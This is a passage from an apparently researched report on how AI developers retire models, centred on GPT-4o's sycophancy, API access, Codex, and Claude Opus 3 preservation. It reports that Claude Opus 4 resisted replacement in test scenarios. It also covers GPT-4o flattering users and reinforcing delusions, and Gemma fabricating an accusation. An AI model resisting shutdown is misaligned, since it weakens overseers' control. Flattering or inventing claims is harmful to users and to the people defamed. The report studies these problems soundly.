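Reactions differed widely by language too. For *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025), Naito and an AI model classified 150 posts from August 8 and 9, and found attachment in 78% of the Japanese posts and 38% of the English ones. The sample is small, and over 90% of it came from X. Naito attributes the gap to cultural differences in how people relate to others, but these posts can't test that explanation. Still, a developer that watches only English-language complaints could badly misjudge how users who speak other languages will react to a removal.

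All three studies drew on people who chose to post in public rather than a random sample of subscribers. They show that demand for GPT-4o had several sources and that attachment was a large one, but they can't show what share of the people who chose the model from the menu were attached to it.

### Attachment as a symptom of the flaw

Some people at OpenAI thought users' attachment to GPT-4o was itself a reason to withdraw it. In November 2025 a member of the technical staff who posts as Roon called it "an insufficiently aligned model" and hoped it would die soon. Wu's account records the post, which its author or X later removed. In August OpenAI had listed reducing "unhealthy levels of emotional reliance" among GPT-5's improvements over GPT-4o.

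Users can become loyal to a sycophantic model because of the same behavior that harms them. After months of being told that their ideas are brilliant and their suspicions justified, a user will probably describe the model as insightful and supportive. That praise is poor evidence that the model is good for them, and unusually intense praise is a reason to look more closely.

The campaigners replied that the replacement did not do what they needed. In August 2025 some complained that GPT-5 was less creative, less reliable on complicated work and unpleasant to deal with. OpenAI partly conceded this by changing the personality and creative abilities of its next two models before removing GPT-4o again. Many campaigners also resented the suggestion that they were ill or deluded. Wu found that 13% of posts that made a demand objected to stigma, including descriptions of users as addicted or delusional.

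A developer can test some of these complaints by giving writers unlabeled answers from both models and asking which they prefer. Keeman and Keeman's results weaken the complaint about lost empathy, but their scenarios did not include creative or professional work. If blind tests show that a replacement is worse at someone's work, the complaint is valid even if that person is also attached to the old model.

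Users' attachment to a model is a reason to check for harm, but it doesn't prove harm, because attachment can come from loneliness, habit or good service as well as from flattery. To find out whether attached users were harmed, researchers would need to compare how they fared after losing the model with how similar users who kept it fared. Neither Wu nor Lai could do this, because they had only what people wrote.

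The studies suggest that a developer would find it hard to serve people who need an old model for work while turning away those who have bonded with it. In Lai's sample, nearly half the posts about work dependence also expressed attachment. In Wu's, 63% of posts that cited personalized support or a history of working together also cited trust or a relationship. The same person often has both motives, so asking applicants why they want the model will not cleanly separate the two groups.

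### Whether payment kept vulnerable people out

A subscription limits an old model to people with the money and motivation to pay for it, and neither has much to do with whether flattery will harm them. The payment requirement did exclude some people at risk, because most users do not pay. It is less clear that being excluded protected them before OpenAI's October update, since they moved to the free version of GPT-5, which had done worse than the paid version in Shen and colleagues' test.

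In the posts Lai collected, some of the people asking for GPT-4o said they had mental health problems. They mostly said the model helped them, and some may have been right. But charging a monthly fee would not have identified those who were wrong, and a subscription does not reliably establish a user's age. By January 2026, OpenAI was using a separate system in most markets to predict which users were under 18.

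OpenAI estimates that 0.15% of users show heightened emotional attachment in a given week. If 800,000 people chose GPT-4o and were no more likely than other users to show it, about 1,200 of them would have done so each week. If they were 50 times as likely, the number would have been about 60,000. Nobody outside OpenAI can say where in that range the true number lies, and not everyone who was attached came to harm.

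By November 2025, lawsuits over suicides had become part of the argument about GPT-4o's future. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz discussed the lawsuits and the model's future together that month in a post that Wu cites. The date of the conversations in a lawsuit matters more than the filing date when judging the choice to keep GPT-4o on the menu for subscribers. A complaint about conversations before August 7, 2025, concerns a model that everyone had by default. Only allegations about a subscriber's conversations between the restoration and February 13, 2026, are relevant to the decision to bring the model back. Even if a plaintiff proves them, the harm caused by that decision depends on how GPT-5 would have answered the same person.

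Paying users can also miss a correction. According to Releasebot, OpenAI updated GPT-6 in ChatGPT on October 29, 2026, to make it flatter users less. The update went to people on the free plan and the cheaper Go plan. On the Plus and Pro plans, it changed only the model that takes over when a subscriber hits a usage limit, not the main model. The main model may have needed the correction less, but a more expensive plan is not necessarily safer.

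### Replika and GPT-5.6

In 2023, the companion app Replika removed erotic role-play, and many users reacted as though their companion had died, according to research that Lai summarizes. Replika later restored the removed features for existing users. By contrast, any ChatGPT subscriber could use GPT-4o after its return, including people who had never used it before. If a menu is limited to existing users, the group can only shrink. However, this keeps the model available to the people who have used it longest, who may be the most vulnerable to the flaw.

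OpenAI began offering GPT-5.6 Sol in ChatGPT in July 2026 and announced on November 23 that it planned to remove the model a month later. Blake (2026) reported in *ChatGPT-5.6 fans mourn model’s demise as OpenAI confirms retirement date* that users called its replacement, GPT-6.2, inferior. Yet GPT-5.6 Sol did not have GPT-4o's reputation for sycophancy, and in August OpenAI had updated it to correct users when agreeing would not help them. If people also mourn a model tuned to correct them, a backlash is weak evidence of sycophancy. Developers may learn more from what users complain about, but nobody has systematically compared the protests over the two models.

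OpenAI also allowed exceptions for GPT-5.6, on different grounds from those for GPT-4o. Sol will remain available after December 23 through an offering called Daybreak Blue. Workspaces that require OpenAI to run the models in the United Arab Emirates will keep a related model, GPT-5.6 Terra, for now, probably because the newer GPT-6.1 Terra does not support that requirement. An exception like this is easy to define and end because the developer can verify a technical need much more easily than a preference for one model's manner.

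### Setting up a legacy menu

The developer should first decide who is eligible, because it is difficult to take a model away from people once they have access. For a sycophantic model, the worst rule is probably the one OpenAI used for GPT-4o, which gave access to anyone who paid. Limiting access to people who used the model before its removal would at least keep new people from becoming attached to it. If the main reason to keep the model is that people use it for work, the developer could go further and offer it only inside tools built for a task, as OpenAI did with custom GPTs for organizations. Some people would still use those tools for companionship, but it would take more effort.

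A warning needs to name the flaw. The label "legacy" means only that a model is old, which someone who likes the model may take as a recommendation. A more useful notice would say that the model agrees with false beliefs more often than its replacement does, and give an example. It should describe the model's behavior without diagnosing the user, because many campaigners objected to stigma. Even a good warning will have limited effect on people already convinced that the model understands them, so a developer should not count on it to reduce harm much.

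Safeguards can do more, but they also change what subscribers are paying for. OpenAI routed some sensitive conversations away from GPT-4o while it was on the menu, and changes of this kind provoked much of the anger that Wu recorded. A developer that intends to restrict the old model should say so when the menu opens, so that subscribers can decide whether the restricted version is worth having and don't discover later that they have been talking to something else. If the model is acceptable only with safeguards that its users reject, the developer has a reason to close the menu.

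The total extra harm from keeping an old model on the menu depends on how long it stays there. In the notation used earlier, keeping it instead of retiring it fully adds fk(1 − r) of the original weekly harm each week. Suppose that 0.1% of use remains, the people who stay suffer 50 times the average harm, and the replacement is a third as harmful. The extra harm each week is then about 3.3% of the original weekly total. Over the 27 weeks between GPT-4o's two removals, this would add up to roughly the harm the model did in one week as everyone's default. The real figure could be well above or below that. More people probably used GPT-4o at the start of the period than at the end, which would raise the figure, but the replacement was less of an improvement until October, which would lower it.

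Naito recommends a short overlap, open to everyone, with a clearly announced schedule. This works for people who need time to rebuild their work, and 90 days, the period OpenAI gave for o3, is a reasonable starting point. It works less well for users who are attached to the model, because waiting does not lessen the loss and more months of conversation may deepen the bond. They need to know the retirement date from the beginning and have a way to export their conversations.

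The developer can make an extension depend on whether the replacement is safer. If independent tests show that the new model is no safer for the people concerned, removing the old one from the menu on schedule gains little, and it is better to fix the replacement first. Once the replacement is clearly safer, neither low usage nor loud protest is a good reason to change the date.

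## Removing a model from the app but keeping it in the API

When a model leaves the chat app but stays in the API, people who used it only in the app lose access, while companies that built products on it may notice no change. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT on February 13, 2026, but kept it in the API. When it announced the removal, the company wrote, "In the API, there are no changes at this time."

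OpenAI often retires models in this order, whether or not they are flawed. According to OpenAI's *Model release notes*, removing o3 from ChatGPT in 2026 did not affect the API either. OpenAI retired GPT-4.5 in the opposite order. Its API version ended on July 14, 2025, according to OpenAI's *Deprecations*, but subscribers could still choose it in ChatGPT for almost another year.

Keeping a model in the API spares businesses a sudden failure, which many of them are badly prepared for. Kim (2026), in *When the Model Retires*, searched GitHub, the code-sharing site, for changes that developers made when OpenAI, Anthropic or Google retired a model. An estimated 82% of the moves away from retired models came after the shutdown date, and the median one came 39 days late. Some of those apps were probably not in active use, since only 40% of the late changes were clearly emergency repairs. Other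 failures went unnoticed, including one in which a dog-breed identification app labeled every dog a golden retriever after losing its model.

Other companies that use the model through the API do not get ChatGPT's protections, such as age prediction and the routing of sensitive conversations. They have to build their own or do without. Kirgis and colleagues found that GPT-4o behaved nearly twice as harmfully through the API as in ChatGPT, which gives a rough idea of how much protection these companies' products may lack.

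### One request through another company's app

Suppose a 16-year-old uses a companion app to talk to a character called Mira. Late one night she writes that her friends are plotting against her. The only company she knows she is dealing with is the app's maker, which decided whether to check her age and how long she can talk.

The app's server now combines her message with instructions to play an affectionate friend, notes from earlier chats, the recent conversation and the name of a snapshot, such as gpt-4o-2024-11-20. The app's maker is responsible for everything the server adds. An instruction to support the user whatever she says would probably make a sycophantic model worse. The choice of model may also be years old. Kim found that 94% of the apps that changed models had the model's name written directly into their code, where nobody needs to look at it until it stops working.

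The request reaches OpenAI with the app's API key, a secret code that identifies the paying account. OpenAI is responsible for how the model behaves and for enforcing its usage rules against the app. It can see the text, but the account belongs to the app's maker, so OpenAI may not know who wrote the message or how old she is. It can refuse the request, or close the account and cut off every user of the app. OpenAI offers a separate moderation model that detects harmful text, but the app has to call it.

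The app then receives the answer and can screen it, add a helpline number or pass it on unchanged. The girl reads it as Mira's reply, and the app doesn't have to tell her that it came from GPT-4o. If the answer supports her belief that her friends are plotting, OpenAI can blame the character's instructions and the missing age check, while the app's maker can blame the model that OpenAI sold it.

Sometimes even the business offering a product does not know which model the product uses. Digital Matters' *The GPT-4o Shutdown Is January 14* (2026) warned website owners that their AI plugins might be running on GPT-4o mini. In that case, the plugin's author chose the model, the site's owner installed the plugin, and visitors see only the website.

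A product's maker can, however, separate risky uses from safe ones more finely than the model's developer can. GitHub's *Deprecation of GPT-4o in Copilot Chat* (August 2025) announced that the company's programming assistant would no longer offer GPT-4o for chat but would still use it for code completion. GitHub did not mention sycophancy, but this is a sensible way to keep a sycophantic model, because people using code completion aren't asking the model whether their beliefs are justified.

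### GPT-4o's dates in the API

OpenAI withdrew the text versions of GPT-4o from the API in stages. The dates come from OpenAI's current list and its *Deprecations* page as of August 2026.

| Version | Notice | Shutdown | Length of notice | Reason on OpenAI's page |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| chatgpt-4o-latest | November 18, 2025 | February 17, 2026 | 91 days | None |
| gpt-4o-2024-05-13 | April 22, 2026 | October 23, 2026 | 184 days | To improve reliability and make choosing a model easier |
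| gpt-4o-2024-08-06 and gpt-4o-2024-11-20 | October 14, 2026 | January 14, 2027 (planned) | 92 days | None |

The undated name chatgpt-4o-latest pointed to the version of GPT-4o that ChatGPT was using. VentureBeat reported in November 2025 that OpenAI regarded it as a legacy system with relatively little API use. At that time, OpenAI had not announced a date for removing GPT-4o from ChatGPT. It later removed the model from ChatGPT four days before shutting down chatgpt-4o-latest in the API.

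The May 2024 snapshot was part of a much larger shutdown that included GPT-4 and o1. *Fim de uma era* (Batista, 2026) reported that OpenAI carried it out on October 23. On December 4, *AI Model Deadlines, December 15 to January 22* (Digital Matters, 2026) still listed the January date for the last two snapshots. If OpenAI keeps to that date, some version of GPT-4o will have stayed in the API for 335 days after the model left ChatGPT.

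The last notice was about half the six months that OpenAI normally promises for generally available models. Its minimum for specialized variants is three months. OpenAI did not give a reason on the page or say whether it was using its exception for safety and compliance concerns. GPT-4o mini, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini have the same notice and shutdown dates, but OpenAI gave GPT-5.1 a full six months in a notice issued two weeks earlier.

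Some API customers also have their own fine-tuned versions of GPT-4o, which will stop working when the underlying snapshot does. In May 2026, OpenAI stopped offering fine-tuning to organizations that had never used it, and on January 6, 2027, it will stop letting the remaining customers create new fine-tuned models.

### The version people wanted did not stay

OpenAI kept changing GPT-4o in ChatGPT during 2025 but did not preserve the later versions as dated snapshots. On March 27, 2025, it announced an update, saying the model had better intuition and creativity, followed instructions more closely and used fewer emojis. The software blogger Willison (2025) complained that the only release notes were a single tweet. OpenAI released the new version to developers as chatgpt-4o-latest and, as Wu reports, planned to bring the improvements to a dated model. It had not done so when Wu wrote in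 August 2026, and the newest text snapshot on OpenAI's current list is still from November 20, 2024.

After February 17, 2026, API customers had a version of GPT-4o that OpenAI had frozen more than eight months before the protests of August 2025. The version the campaigners remembered was no longer available in either the app or the API. IANS's *Users mourn the loss of their ‘romantic’ companion as OpenAI retires GPT-4o* reports that Chinese fans thought the remaining API model was much worse than chatgpt-4o-latest, which they found more communicative.

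This mismatch probably reduced the number of people who switched to the API to keep using the model. Someone who misses a particular way of talking has less reason to pay for a version that lacks it. But there is little reason to think the older snapshots were safe. Nicholls and colleagues classed the May 2024 snapshot as high-risk for reinforcing delusions, and it remained in the API for eight months after OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT.

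It is hard to establish whether the November 2024 snapshot is better or worse than the last ChatGPT version, because outsiders can no longer run the ChatGPT version to compare them directly. Moore and colleagues' rerun of GPT-4o looked less harmful than the original ChatGPT transcripts, and a difference between versions is one possible reason, but not the only one. A company that builds on the November snapshot should test that snapshot, because the complaints about ChatGPT and the praise for it describe a model that is not quite the same.

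### Whether ChatGPT users followed GPT-4o elsewhere

At least one service tried to attract people who had lost GPT-4o, but there is no good evidence of how many switched. *The surprise deprecation of GPT-4o for ChatGPT consumers* (Willison, 2025), published on August 8, 2025, the day after the first removal, suggested there might be "a small but determined rush" to other chat apps that used the API. OpenAI restored the model for subscribers within days, so most subscribers had little reason to leave until February 2026.

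The seller of a web app called gpt4oll markets it as a way to keep chatting with GPT-4o now that ChatGPT has retired the model. The top plan costs $28 a month. Customers can also pay $4 a month and supply their own OpenAI API key, in which case OpenAI bills them directly for what they use. This advertising shows that the seller expected demand, but not that the demand existed.

Developers were also building companions on the model before OpenAI withdrew the ChatGPT version from the API. In *Feedback on Deprecation of ChatGPT-4o Feb 17, 2026 API Endpoint*, a post on OpenAI's developer forum, one of them described GPT-4o as essential for "emotionally expressive assistants" and for characters that persist across sessions. The developer complained, among other things, that newer models refuse more often. For some of these products, a refusal may be what the user needs, but the post gives no examples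 to judge by.

In Wu's data, only 1,331 of about 57,400 classifiable #keep4o posts (2.3%) were mainly about ways to replace GPT-4o or keep using it, a category that included switching to other companies' models as well as using the API. This is only weak evidence that few people left, because people who had found a satisfactory substitute had less reason to keep posting under the hashtag.

The API's cost may have put some people off. In November 2025, according to VentureBeat, GPT-4o cost $2.50 per million tokens (word fragments) of input and $10 per million of output. An app normally resends the earlier conversation with each new message, so long conversations become expensive. A message with 8,000 tokens of history and a 200-token answer costs about 2.2 cents. Fifty of these a day would cost about $33 a month, although OpenAI's discount for repeated input could cut that by almost half.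 ChatGPT's $20 subscription cost the same however much a person talked. Charging by the token therefore discourages the long conversations in which GPT-4o tended to get worse, but only if the user pays the bill.

Probably far fewer people moved than had chosen GPT-4o in ChatGPT. Those who moved had looked for a new service, paid for it and accepted an older version of the model, so they were probably among the most attached. In the earlier notation, f may have fallen a lot while k rose.

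### Dedicated capacity after the shutdown date

After a model's shutdown date, some developers may be able to buy dedicated capacity, which is computing power reserved for one customer. OpenAI directs interested developers to its sales team and does not publish a price, a list of eligible models or any safety conditions. Model developers can also grant researchers access to old models on request, but a buyer of dedicated capacity can be a business with paying users of its own.

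OpenAI's definition of a shutdown has changed to fit this offer better. In August 2026 its page defined a shut-down model as one that was "no longer accessible", though the page already mentioned dedicated capacity. OpenAI now defines it as a model that no longer accepts requests through the standard API.

As a result, outsiders cannot tell from the published date alone whether GPT-4o has stopped running for customers after January 14, 2027. OpenAI has published nothing showing that anyone has bought dedicated capacity for GPT-4o. A hobbyist who wants to keep a favorite character could hardly afford it, but a large companion-app business might, and it could then keep serving the model to hundreds of thousands of users.

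Selling to a few known customers does have one safety advantage. OpenAI could ask each buyer how it will use the model, require age checks and crisis procedures in the contract, and inspect the product before the old model's shutdown date. If the model was retired because it harms people, those conditions should be public, because the buyer's users take no part in the negotiation and may not know the model was retired.

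### Google's removal of Gemma from AI Studio

In the autumn of 2025, Google closed one channel to Gemma, a family of small models whose weights anyone can download, but left the API open. It was responding to a different kind of flaw. In a letter to Google's chief executive on October 30, Blackburn (2025), a Republican senator from Tennessee, complained about Gemma's answer when asked whether she had ever been accused of rape. The model invented an accusation by a state trooper during a 1987 campaign and produced links to news articles about it. There was no such accusation, Blackburn's campaign was in 1998, and the links led to error pages or unrelated stories. She demanded that Google shut the model down until the company could control it.

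The next day, Google announced that it had removed Gemma from AI Studio, its website for trying models and building apps. Google explained, in a statement quoted by VentureBeat, that people who were not developers had been asking Gemma factual questions there, even though users must attest that they are developers. It said it wanted to prevent confusion. Google also said, in a statement quoted by Fortune (2025), that Gemma was not "meant for factual assistance or for consumers to use". The announcement did not address the details of Senator Marsha Blackburn's letter, according to a news story her office reprinted in *ICYMI in TechCrunch* (2025).

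Blackburn also accused Google of bias against conservatives. *Google responds to Sen. Blackburn in AI "hallucination" clash* (Axios, 2025) reports Google's reply that such fabrications are a technical problem common to language models and affect people across the political spectrum. Blackburn (2025) wrote again on November 19, saying that Google considered removing Gemma from AI Studio sufficient, even though developers had already put its weights into hundreds of other products, which the removal did not affect.

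She was right on that last point. Developers have downloaded Gemma models more than 400 million times and made over 100,000 variants, according to Google's *Gemma 4*, the announcement of a later generation. Closing the API as well would have inconvenienced the companies that used it, but anyone with a copy of the weights could have kept using the model.

The removal helped with the problem that Google described. Someone who had mistaken Gemma for a reference tool could no longer reach it on that website, and might turn to Gemini, Google's main consumer model, instead. Blackburn reported that Gemini did not invent an accusation when asked the same question, which suggests that sending people to Gemini would reduce harm for this question. She also took the result as proof that Google could have prevented Gemma's answer, but one question put to a different model is weak evidence for that.

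However, the harm to people a model defames depends on how many others see and believe the falsehood, whichever channel it came through. An app built on Gemma can show it to readers who have never heard of AI Studio. Google has since offered Gemma 4 in AI Studio, so it did not permanently exclude the whole family from the site.

### When API-only service reduces harm

API-only service reduces harm when most of the harm came from people talking to the model in the developer's app and the remaining products use the model for narrow tasks. For example, GPT-4o can't flatter users in software that only uses it to sort invoices. But if the people most affected can find the same model in a companion app with weaker protections, API-only service mainly moves the harm there.

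A short calculation gives the point at which removing a model from the app becomes worse than leaving it on a paid menu. Take the people who would have chosen the model from the menu, and set the harm they would have suffered there at 1. Suppose a share m of them follow the model to other companies' apps, where the harm rate is s times as high, while the rest move to a replacement whose harm rate is r. The group's harm after the removal is

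ms + (1 − m)r

If s is above 1 and r is below 1, removal is better than the menu as long as m is less than (1 − r)/(s − r). For example, if the replacement is one-third as harmful and outside apps are twice as harmful as ChatGPT, removal is better when fewer than 40% of users follow the model. If outside apps are three times as harmful, the limit falls to 25%. If they are no more harmful than ChatGPT, removal is better however many users follow the model, except that it makes no difference when all of them do and the outside apps are exactly as harmful.

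For GPT-4o, m was probably well below 40%, because using the model through the API took effort and money, and fans had a low opinion of the version that remained there. Removing it from ChatGPT in February 2026 therefore probably reduced harm among the people who had been using it there. The doubling of harm is only a rough estimate, since Kirgis and colleagues tested the bare API, and an app might reduce harm with good safeguards or increase it through the character it gives the model.

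The calculation leaves out everyone who was already using GPT-4o through another company's product, because the removal did not affect them. OpenAI's 0.1% figure covered only ChatGPT users, so it understates how much people continued to use the model. OpenAI knows which accounts send requests to each snapshot and could publish the totals.

A developer that keeps a sycophantic model in the API should also find out which customers run companion, counseling or children's apps, and either move them to a safer model first or ask them for evidence of their own safeguards. Email alone is unlikely to be enough. Kim found that the account that receives a retirement notice sometimes belongs to a contractor, and that several app developers learned of a shutdown only when their requests failed. Kim proposes putting warnings in the API's responses, where they would reach the software still calling the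 model. A developer that insists on a change is unlikely to lose many customers, since only about 8% of the apps in Kim's study switched to another provider when their model was retired.

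## Keeping a retired model available to researchers

When a developer shuts a model down in both its app and its API, outside researchers normally lose access too. Anthropic acknowledges this as a drawback of its own retirements. If a developer makes an exception for research, far fewer people will use the model than would through a paid menu or an open API, and most of them will know about the flaw and won't be asking the model for comfort or advice. In the notation used earlier, f is close to zero and k is probably below 1, so the residual harm to users should be very small. The harder problem is deciding who gets access and how much of the model they may see.

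### Four ways to keep a model open to study

| Form | Who can reach the model | What they can inspect | Whether the developer can revoke access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access by application | Anyone whose request the developer approves | Answers to their own prompts | Yes |
| Research program | People who meet the program's criteria | Usually answers only, though a program can offer more | Yes, unless it has promised a fixed term |
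| Internal study of preserved weights | The developer's staff and anyone they invite | The weights, the model's internal activity and the training records | Yes |
| Public release of weights | Anyone with enough computing power | The weights and internal activity, but not the training data unless the developer publishes that too | No |

When access is by application, the developer reviews each request and enables the model for approved API accounts. A research program adds standing rules about who qualifies. Anthropic's External Researcher Program requires applicants to outline a project for staff to review, according to the LessWrong post *Economics of Claude 3 Opus Inference*. Researchers with either kind of access can measure how often a model endorses a delusion, but they normally can't examine its internals to find out why.

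A program for researchers may not include old models. In July 2026 OpenAI offered 100,000 academics a year of free use worth about $200 a month, according to Axios' *OpenAI offers 100,000 academics free ChatGPT access* (2026). The offer covers frontier models, starting with the GPT-5.6 family, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT for academic researchers* (2026). It is for people who use AI in mathematics and science, not for those who study AI itself. Because GPT-5.6 Sol is due to leave ChatGPT in December, some participants may lose the model they started with before their free year ends.

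Internal study allows the most detailed research, but the fewest people can take part. Staff with the weights can record what happens inside the model as it answers, retrain copies of it and try to trace a flaw to a particular change in training. Outsiders see only what the company decides to publish. For example, nobody outside OpenAI can test the company's explanation of the April 2025 sycophancy.

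Public release of the weights is the only form of access that lasts without the developer's cooperation. Researchers who hold the weights are also safe from government interference. Dong, Locatelli and colleagues (2026) point out in *Critical Model Lifecycle Dependency for Scientific Progress* that the US government suspended access to Anthropic's Fable model, which customers could reach only through hosted services. But the developer cannot undo a release, even if someone puts a sycophantic model in a companion app with no age check.

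According to Axios, OpenAI and Anthropic say that restricting access to weights helps prevent misuse, while researchers argue that limited access hampers independent evaluation. The companies' argument gets weaker as a model ages, because once freely available models can do everything the old one could, releasing it gives an attacker little that is new. Age doesn't make a sycophantic model safer to release, because the harm comes from how it behaves rather than what it can do, and the people most attached to it might be among the first to download it.

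### OpenAI's withdrawal of Codex

Codex was an early OpenAI model for writing computer code, which the company had offered since 2021 as a free, limited test version. On Monday, March 20, 2023, OpenAI announced that it would shut the model down that Thursday, giving researchers three days to finish any experiments that depended on it. The AI Snake Oil blog post *OpenAI’s policies hinder reproducible research on language models* counted 96 computer science preprints with Codex in their abstracts and described this as an undercount.

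OpenAI reversed itself within days. A company spokesperson, Logan Kilpatrick, had defended the short notice by pointing out that Codex was a limited test from the start. But the chief executive, Sam Altman, then wrote, "We didn’t realize how much people liked this model", and promised to keep supporting it for researchers, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI kills its Codex code model, recommends GPT3.5 instead* (2023).

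The arrangement was vague. AI Snake Oil complained that researchers had to fill out a form without knowing who counted as a researcher, how long a decision would take or how many people OpenAI would approve. OpenAI promised access only "for a limited period of time". The main Codex model was still running on June 2, when OpenAI reported a 15-minute outage (*Outage on code-davinci-002*, 2023). In July, OpenAI set the final shutdown for January 4, 2024, a little over nine months after the original date.

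Customers who had already set up the model on Microsoft's Azure cloud by early July 2023 had longer access, until July 5, 2024, according to Microsoft's *Azure OpenAI Service deprecated models*. In the spring of 2024, a researcher's best chance of rerunning an old experiment was therefore through an existing Azure account rather than OpenAI's research program.

### Claude Opus 3

Anthropic released Claude Opus 3 in March 2024 and announced on June 30, 2025, that it would retire the model. It planned from the start to keep Opus 3 for paying subscribers to claude.ai, its chat site, and for approved members of its research program. *Economics of Claude 3 Opus Inference* welcomed the exception for researchers but reported that some of them questioned whether the application process served any purpose.

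On November 4, 2025, Anthropic promised in its *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025) to keep the weights of all its publicly released models for at least as long as the company exists. The promise also covers models put to significant internal use from then on. Anthropic also promised to interview each model before retirement about its development and use, and to store the transcripts with the weights. It did not promise to act on any preferences a model expressed.

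Anthropic had already tried the interview on Claude Sonnet 3.6. The model's answers were mostly neutral about its retirement but included requests for a standard interview process and more support for users who had come to value a particular model. Anthropic then wrote a standard protocol and published a support page for users changing models.

The company gave four reasons for the policy. The two practical ones were that some users value a specific model and that researchers can learn from old models by comparing them with new ones. The third was that retiring a model can create a safety risk. In fictional test scenarios, Claude Opus 4 argued for its continued existence when it faced replacement, especially by a model that did not share its values. It strongly preferred ethical means, but took actions Anthropic considered misaligned when the scenario left no other option. Anthropic is trying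 to train models to respond differently and hopes to make retirement less alarming to them.

Anthropic cited no test in which a promise to preserve a model's weights reduced its resistance to replacement, though it is reasonable to think a model would have less reason to resist if its weights will survive. Preserving the weights costs little, which is a good reason to make the promise even if the benefit is uncertain, but a developer should not treat it as a substitute for controls on a model that might resist shutdown.

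Anthropic called its fourth reason, model welfare, the most speculative. Models might have morally relevant experiences or preferences that retirement affects. Meditations on Digital Minds' *Model weight preservation* considers the commitments a good precedent, but argues that the case for preservation as a direct benefit to models is weaker than it may first seem. It is unclear what a model gains from having its weights stored if nobody runs them.

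Anthropic retired Opus 3 on January 5, 2026. In February it explained in *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* that all paying claude.ai users could still use the model and that others could request it on the API. It could not afford to do this for every model. It chose Opus 3 because many users loved it and researchers found it unusually interesting. It described Opus 3 as its most aligned model at the time of release, and as particularly honest and emotionally sensitive. In the retirement interview, Opus 3's answers expressed a wish to keep sharing its reflections outside conversations with users. Anthropic suggested a blog and planned to post weekly essays for at least three months, which its staff would review but not edit.

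Anthropic kept Opus 3 available because people valued it, so its approach is a poor template for a flawed model. The company encouraged "anyone for whom Claude Opus 3 would be valuable" to apply for API access and intended to approve requests liberally. For a sycophantic model, that policy would give access to the people most attached to it. The qualities Anthropic praised in Opus 3 also resemble what GPT-4o's defenders liked about their model. Anthropic's announcement included no evidence on whether attached subscribers had been harmed.

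Anthropic's current list gives only a retirement date for Opus 3, so it is unclear from the list whether subscribers still have the model in December 2026. Later models do not appear to have received the same treatment. The Decoder's *Anthropic can't stop humanizing its AI models* noted that Anthropic had not committed to repeating it, and the company has since retired seven more models without listing any exceptions. One was Claude Opus 4, which Anthropic had used to illustrate the danger of retirement. It was retired on June 15, 2026, and seems to have become unavailable to outside researchers, while Opus 3, a better-loved model, stayed open. Anthropic still has Opus 4's weights and could restore access.

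### What researchers lose when a model goes

Two large studies in 2026 measured how much published research depends on models that are being retired. In *Model Retirement Creates Reproducibility Risk in Biomedical AI Publications*, Wolfrath, Conroy and colleagues (2026) used GPT-4o to search the abstracts of 61,077 biomedical papers for the language models that researchers had used. They then looked up retirement dates for the 50 most common models, which accounted for 8,931 mentions in 5,242 papers.

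In 42% of those mentions, the developer had already retired the model when the paper came out or was due to retire it within two years. Only 2.9% of the models were already retired at publication, so the problem mostly affects people who try to check a result later. The median time from publication to retirement was 538 days, about a year and a half. Wolfrath and colleagues looked only at papers that named a specific model. Results from papers that mention just "ChatGPT" are even harder to reproduce.

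The 42% figure is already out of date. When the researchers collected the retirement dates in July 2026, OpenAI had not announced one for GPT-4o as a whole, so about 1,300 papers that used it did not count toward the total. In October OpenAI set January 14, 2027, as the shutdown date for the last two snapshots. If all of those papers came out less than two years before that date, the share would rise to 56%. Some are older, so the true figure is between 42% and 56%. The researchers used one of the two snapshots to read the abstracts, but they ran it on Azure, where Microsoft may keep it longer.

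The second study, by Dong and colleagues, covered 74,029 papers on language technology published since 2018. The researchers used a model to extract the names of the AI models used in each paper, with about 95% accuracy in a manual check, and matched those names to the developers' records. They found that 20,575 papers had used a closed model from OpenAI, Google or Anthropic by June 24, 2026. Of these, 71.6% had used at least one version that the developer had since deprecated, and 34.3% had used at least one that it had shut down.

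The higher figure indicates possible future losses, since deprecated models still run. The lower one has probably risen a good deal since June, because GPT-4 appears in 6,513 of the papers and OpenAI shut down its last widely available versions on October 23. Even a paper that used a retired model may have used others that still work. In 1,348 papers, about 7% of those that used closed models, every closed model used had been retired by June.

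AI Snake Oil pointed out that if a researcher repeats an experiment on a newer model and gets a different answer, there is no way to tell whether the original paper was wrong or the models differ. Researchers studying a flaw often want to measure that difference between models. Many results will still hold on newer models, and a paper can be right even if nobody can rerun it.

Public weights reduce this problem but don't remove it. For *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?*, Sarkar (2026) tested eight open models through a commercial hosting service, which withdrew four of them within ten weeks. Another model, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, had failed on all 27 logged attempts. Sarkar later suspected that his own software had stopped waiting too soon, but the service had already retired the model, so he could not check. Someone with enough hardware for the model's 671 billion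 parameters could still run a copy elsewhere, but success there would not prove what had caused the original failures.

### Why study a model after withdrawing it

Moore and colleagues' comparison of GPT-4o with GPT-5.4 is the best available example of useful safety research on a flawed model after a partial retirement. They could run the same test on GPT-4o and its successor only because GPT-4o was still in the API. Otherwise they would have had only old GPT-4o transcripts.

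OpenAI has since shut down the May 2024 snapshot that Nicholls and colleagues tested, so other researchers can no longer check their result through the standard API. After January 14, 2027, researchers will need an exception from OpenAI to test any text version of GPT-4o through that API.

The most valuable version to study may be the April 2025 update, which outsiders cannot run. Companies and outside groups have since built the sycophancy tests that OpenAI lacked at the time, and running them on a model that everyone agrees was sycophantic would be a good way to check them. If the April version passed a test, that test would clearly be inadequate. Researchers could also look for patterns of internal activity that accompany flattery in that version and check whether the same patterns give early warning in newer models.

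Old snapshots are also useful for investigating individual cases. If someone came to harm after months of conversation with a model, an investigator would want to rerun those conversations on the same version and on the alternatives available at the time. Testing a later snapshot with the same product name could make the original seem more or less harmful than it was.

Researchers can learn the most from a deceptive model, but it is also the most dangerous kind to share. They would want to know how it passed its pre-release tests and whether the same method would work again. But giving it internet access or tools in an outside laboratory could recreate the risk that led to its withdrawal, however carefully the developer vets the staff. The sensible compromise is to let outside researchers design experiments that run on the developer's isolated machines.

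### Vetting, leaks and favoritism

The Codex program showed how hard it is to decide who counts as a researcher. A university email address is easy to check, but requiring one would exclude independent researchers, and *Economics of Claude 3 Opus Inference* credits informal exploration of models by enthusiasts with useful work on alignment. If the developer accepts anyone who describes a project, it will admit some people who simply miss the model and perhaps others who want to resell access. With a sycophantic model, admitting a few such people would do limited damage as long as the developer monitors use. For example, a user who sends thousands of intimate late-night messages is probably not running the experiment they described.

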